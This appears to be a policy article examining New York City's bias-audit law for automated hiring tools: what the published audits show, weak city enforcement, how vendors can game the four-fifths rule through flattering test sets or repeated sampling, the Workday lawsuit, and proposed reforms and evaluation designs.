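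In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't mean that half the tools discriminated. A full audit can contain more than 20 ratios once race and sex are combined, some of them for very small groups. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the ratios in the reports behind *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, 52% of audits with 18 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8. The ratios in an audit aren't really independent, but the calculation shows how many audits can contain a low ratio even when few ratios are low.

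All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the race or combined comparisons that contained a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. The audits did find disparities that deserved a closer look, but they seldom included enough detail to investigate them.

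Many auditors also had trouble with the calculations. No ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. Some reports gave selection rates that didn't match the numbers of people in the same table. Others made the results sound better than they were. One report used a traffic-light display that showed green for every result, and all of those results came from test data. One auditor gave "pass" verdicts even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

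### Weak enforcement

The city relies on complaints to find violations, and applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of enforcement in a December 2025 report and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of that report, states that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

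The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These were possible breaches of the audit and disclosure rules, not cases of discrimination, and none had been proved. But the gap is too wide to be explained by borderline judgements. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, and plans to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

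The law seems to have changed some behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. If recruiters replaced it and were more biased than the tool, the disparities would have grown, but they would not have appeared in the published figures because the law doesn't require an audit of recruiters.

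### How to pass without being fair

Even perfect compliance might achieve little if the measure is poor. New York sets no threshold, but auditors and vendors commonly judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. US courts generally first ask whether a difference in selection rates is statistically significant, and often whether it is large enough to matter in practice. If the employer then shows that the procedure is job-related, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well.

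The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first firm fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75. The second passes with 0.81, although its gap of 17 percentage points affects far more Black applicants than the first firm's gap of half a point.

Their most important objection is that when the ratio becomes a target, a vendor worried about its result can change the test set instead of the tool. If a tool selects 80% of well-qualified applicants and 20% of the others, whatever their race, and half of the majority applicants are well qualified, it selects 50% of majority applicants.

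| Minority applicants in the test set | Well qualified | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, resembling the real applicants | 50 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |
| The same 200 plus 50 well-qualified people | 100 | 110 | 44% | 0.88 |

The 50 extra CVs turn a failure into a pass, but the ratio for real applicants is still 0.70. Someone might add extra minority cases innocently, for example to measure an error rate precisely. An auditor can detect the problem only by comparing the qualifications in the test set with those of real applicants.

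Gerchick and colleagues call such practices "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports one that gives a significant result. In discrimination-hacking, an auditor or vendor tries several data sets or models and reports the most flattering result. Chance variation between samples makes this easy. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.75, and the auditor tests it on 200 people from each group. The measured ratio will reach the 0.8 needed to pass about 29% of the time. If the auditor draws five such samples and publishes the best, the tool will pass about 82% of the time.

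The same thing can happen without bad intent. Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine in which developers test a model, remove the inputs that contribute to a gap, rebuild it, and repeat until it passes. This can reduce a real disparity, and the law should encourage developers to search for less discriminatory models. But each round is another chance to pass by luck. The remedy is to keep a final test set that nobody uses during the search, run the chosen model on it once, and publish the result and the number of models tried.

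### Evidence from lawsuits

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that a published summary omits, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. The best-known case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and received only rejections, including one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

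In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an agent of employers that delegate screening to its software. This matters because New York's law makes employers responsible for audits, though they often can't inspect the tools they rent. In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday denies that its software discriminates. The rulings determined who could sue and over which products, but did not decide whether the tools caused unlawful disparities.

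Litigation produces evidence slowly and only in some cases. An applicant has to suspect the software, find a lawyer and go through years of procedure, and a settlement can keep the data private. But a court hearing a contested case would examine the questions that New York's audits leave out, including whether a disparity is justified by the job and whether a better tool was available.

The US government has meanwhile withdrawn from much of this work. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, under which even an unintended adverse impact can be unlawful. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs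 can still bring such claims, but they will have to do so without the commission's power to investigate and possibly without its guidelines. Some states are instead adding rules. Since January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have required employers to give notice of AI use and banned its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### Could better rules repair the audits?

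Defenders of required audits can point out that before 2023 the public had almost no figures on hiring software. Everything critics know about the weaknesses of New York's audits comes from documents that the law forced employers to publish. Despite their objections, Raghavan and Kim also see some value in comparing selection rates. Biased performance reviews can't distort the comparison, and it gives firms a reason to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities.

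Published audits are easily lost, though. Employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier version. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. The City of New York (2025) acknowledges in a planning document that public agencies have no standard audit process and no central place to publish their results.

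Many of these faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository run by the enforcing agency, permanent copies of old audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a version number for each tool. Requiring every large employer to declare whether and how it uses such software would deal with null compliance, because people could then tell whether an employer with no published audit should have had one. Requiring results for each job, with the numbers of applicants, would solve much of the pooling problem.

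A regulator could stop vendors from choosing flattering cases by keeping its own test set. This would cost more, and Raghavan and Kim doubt that it is practical. A tool that analyses video interviews needs videos, and one that scores questionnaires needs answers to those exact questions, so the regulator would have to collect new data for each product. This objection is weaker for the many tools that now read ordinary CVs, because a regulator could keep one secret collection of CVs for all of them, with different sets for different occupations, and renew it each year.

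Raghavan and Kim also propose that developers use the labels in their own data before launch to check whether a given score predicts the same performance in every group and whether the tool is more accurate for some groups than others. These checks would catch a tool that passes a selection-rate test by choosing at random, but they would not detect biased labels. They also can't be fully repeated on live applicants because of selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the people selected. An audit law could reasonably require both these checks before launch and a test of selection rates afterwards.

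### Testing the audits themselves

It is hard to tell whether audits improve anything by comparing one year's with the next. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period, and without version numbers nobody could tell whether a change in the ratios came from a change in the tool or in the applicants. Employers with worsening results could also stop publishing, which would make the remaining audits look better.

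A sounder study would collect selection rates from employers whether or not they had published an audit. Because New York's law covers jobs based on their location, researchers could compare the same firms' vacancies inside and outside the city, before and after July 2023. If disparities shrank more in the city, the law would be a plausible cause. The comparison would miss any benefit that also reached jobs outside the city, as when a vendor fixed a tool for all its customers.

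Researchers could send out fictitious applications, as Kline, Rose and Walters did, to measure what employers do instead of what they report. But that experiment found a gap of only 2.1 percentage points between applications with white and Black names. Detecting whether audits halved such a gap would take roughly 200,000 applications, more than twice as many as the experiment used. Far fewer would be enough only if discrimination were concentrated in the firms the researchers targeted.

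The most convincing study would have the city choose employers at random for a full audit on their own applicants, leave the others under the present rules, and compare the two groups' selection rates for each job a year later. The city should also record each change an employer makes to a tool and the reason for it, since it would otherwise be hard to tell whether the audit caused a fall in disparities. The nearest thing so far is New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research on how hiring and management software affects employees. That research won't show the effects of auditing the software unless some employers face stricter audits than others.

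If 20% of employers had a serious disparity in at least one job, and full audits cut that to 10%, such a trial would need about 400 employers to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Gerchick and colleagues found only 31 organisations that had published any audit.
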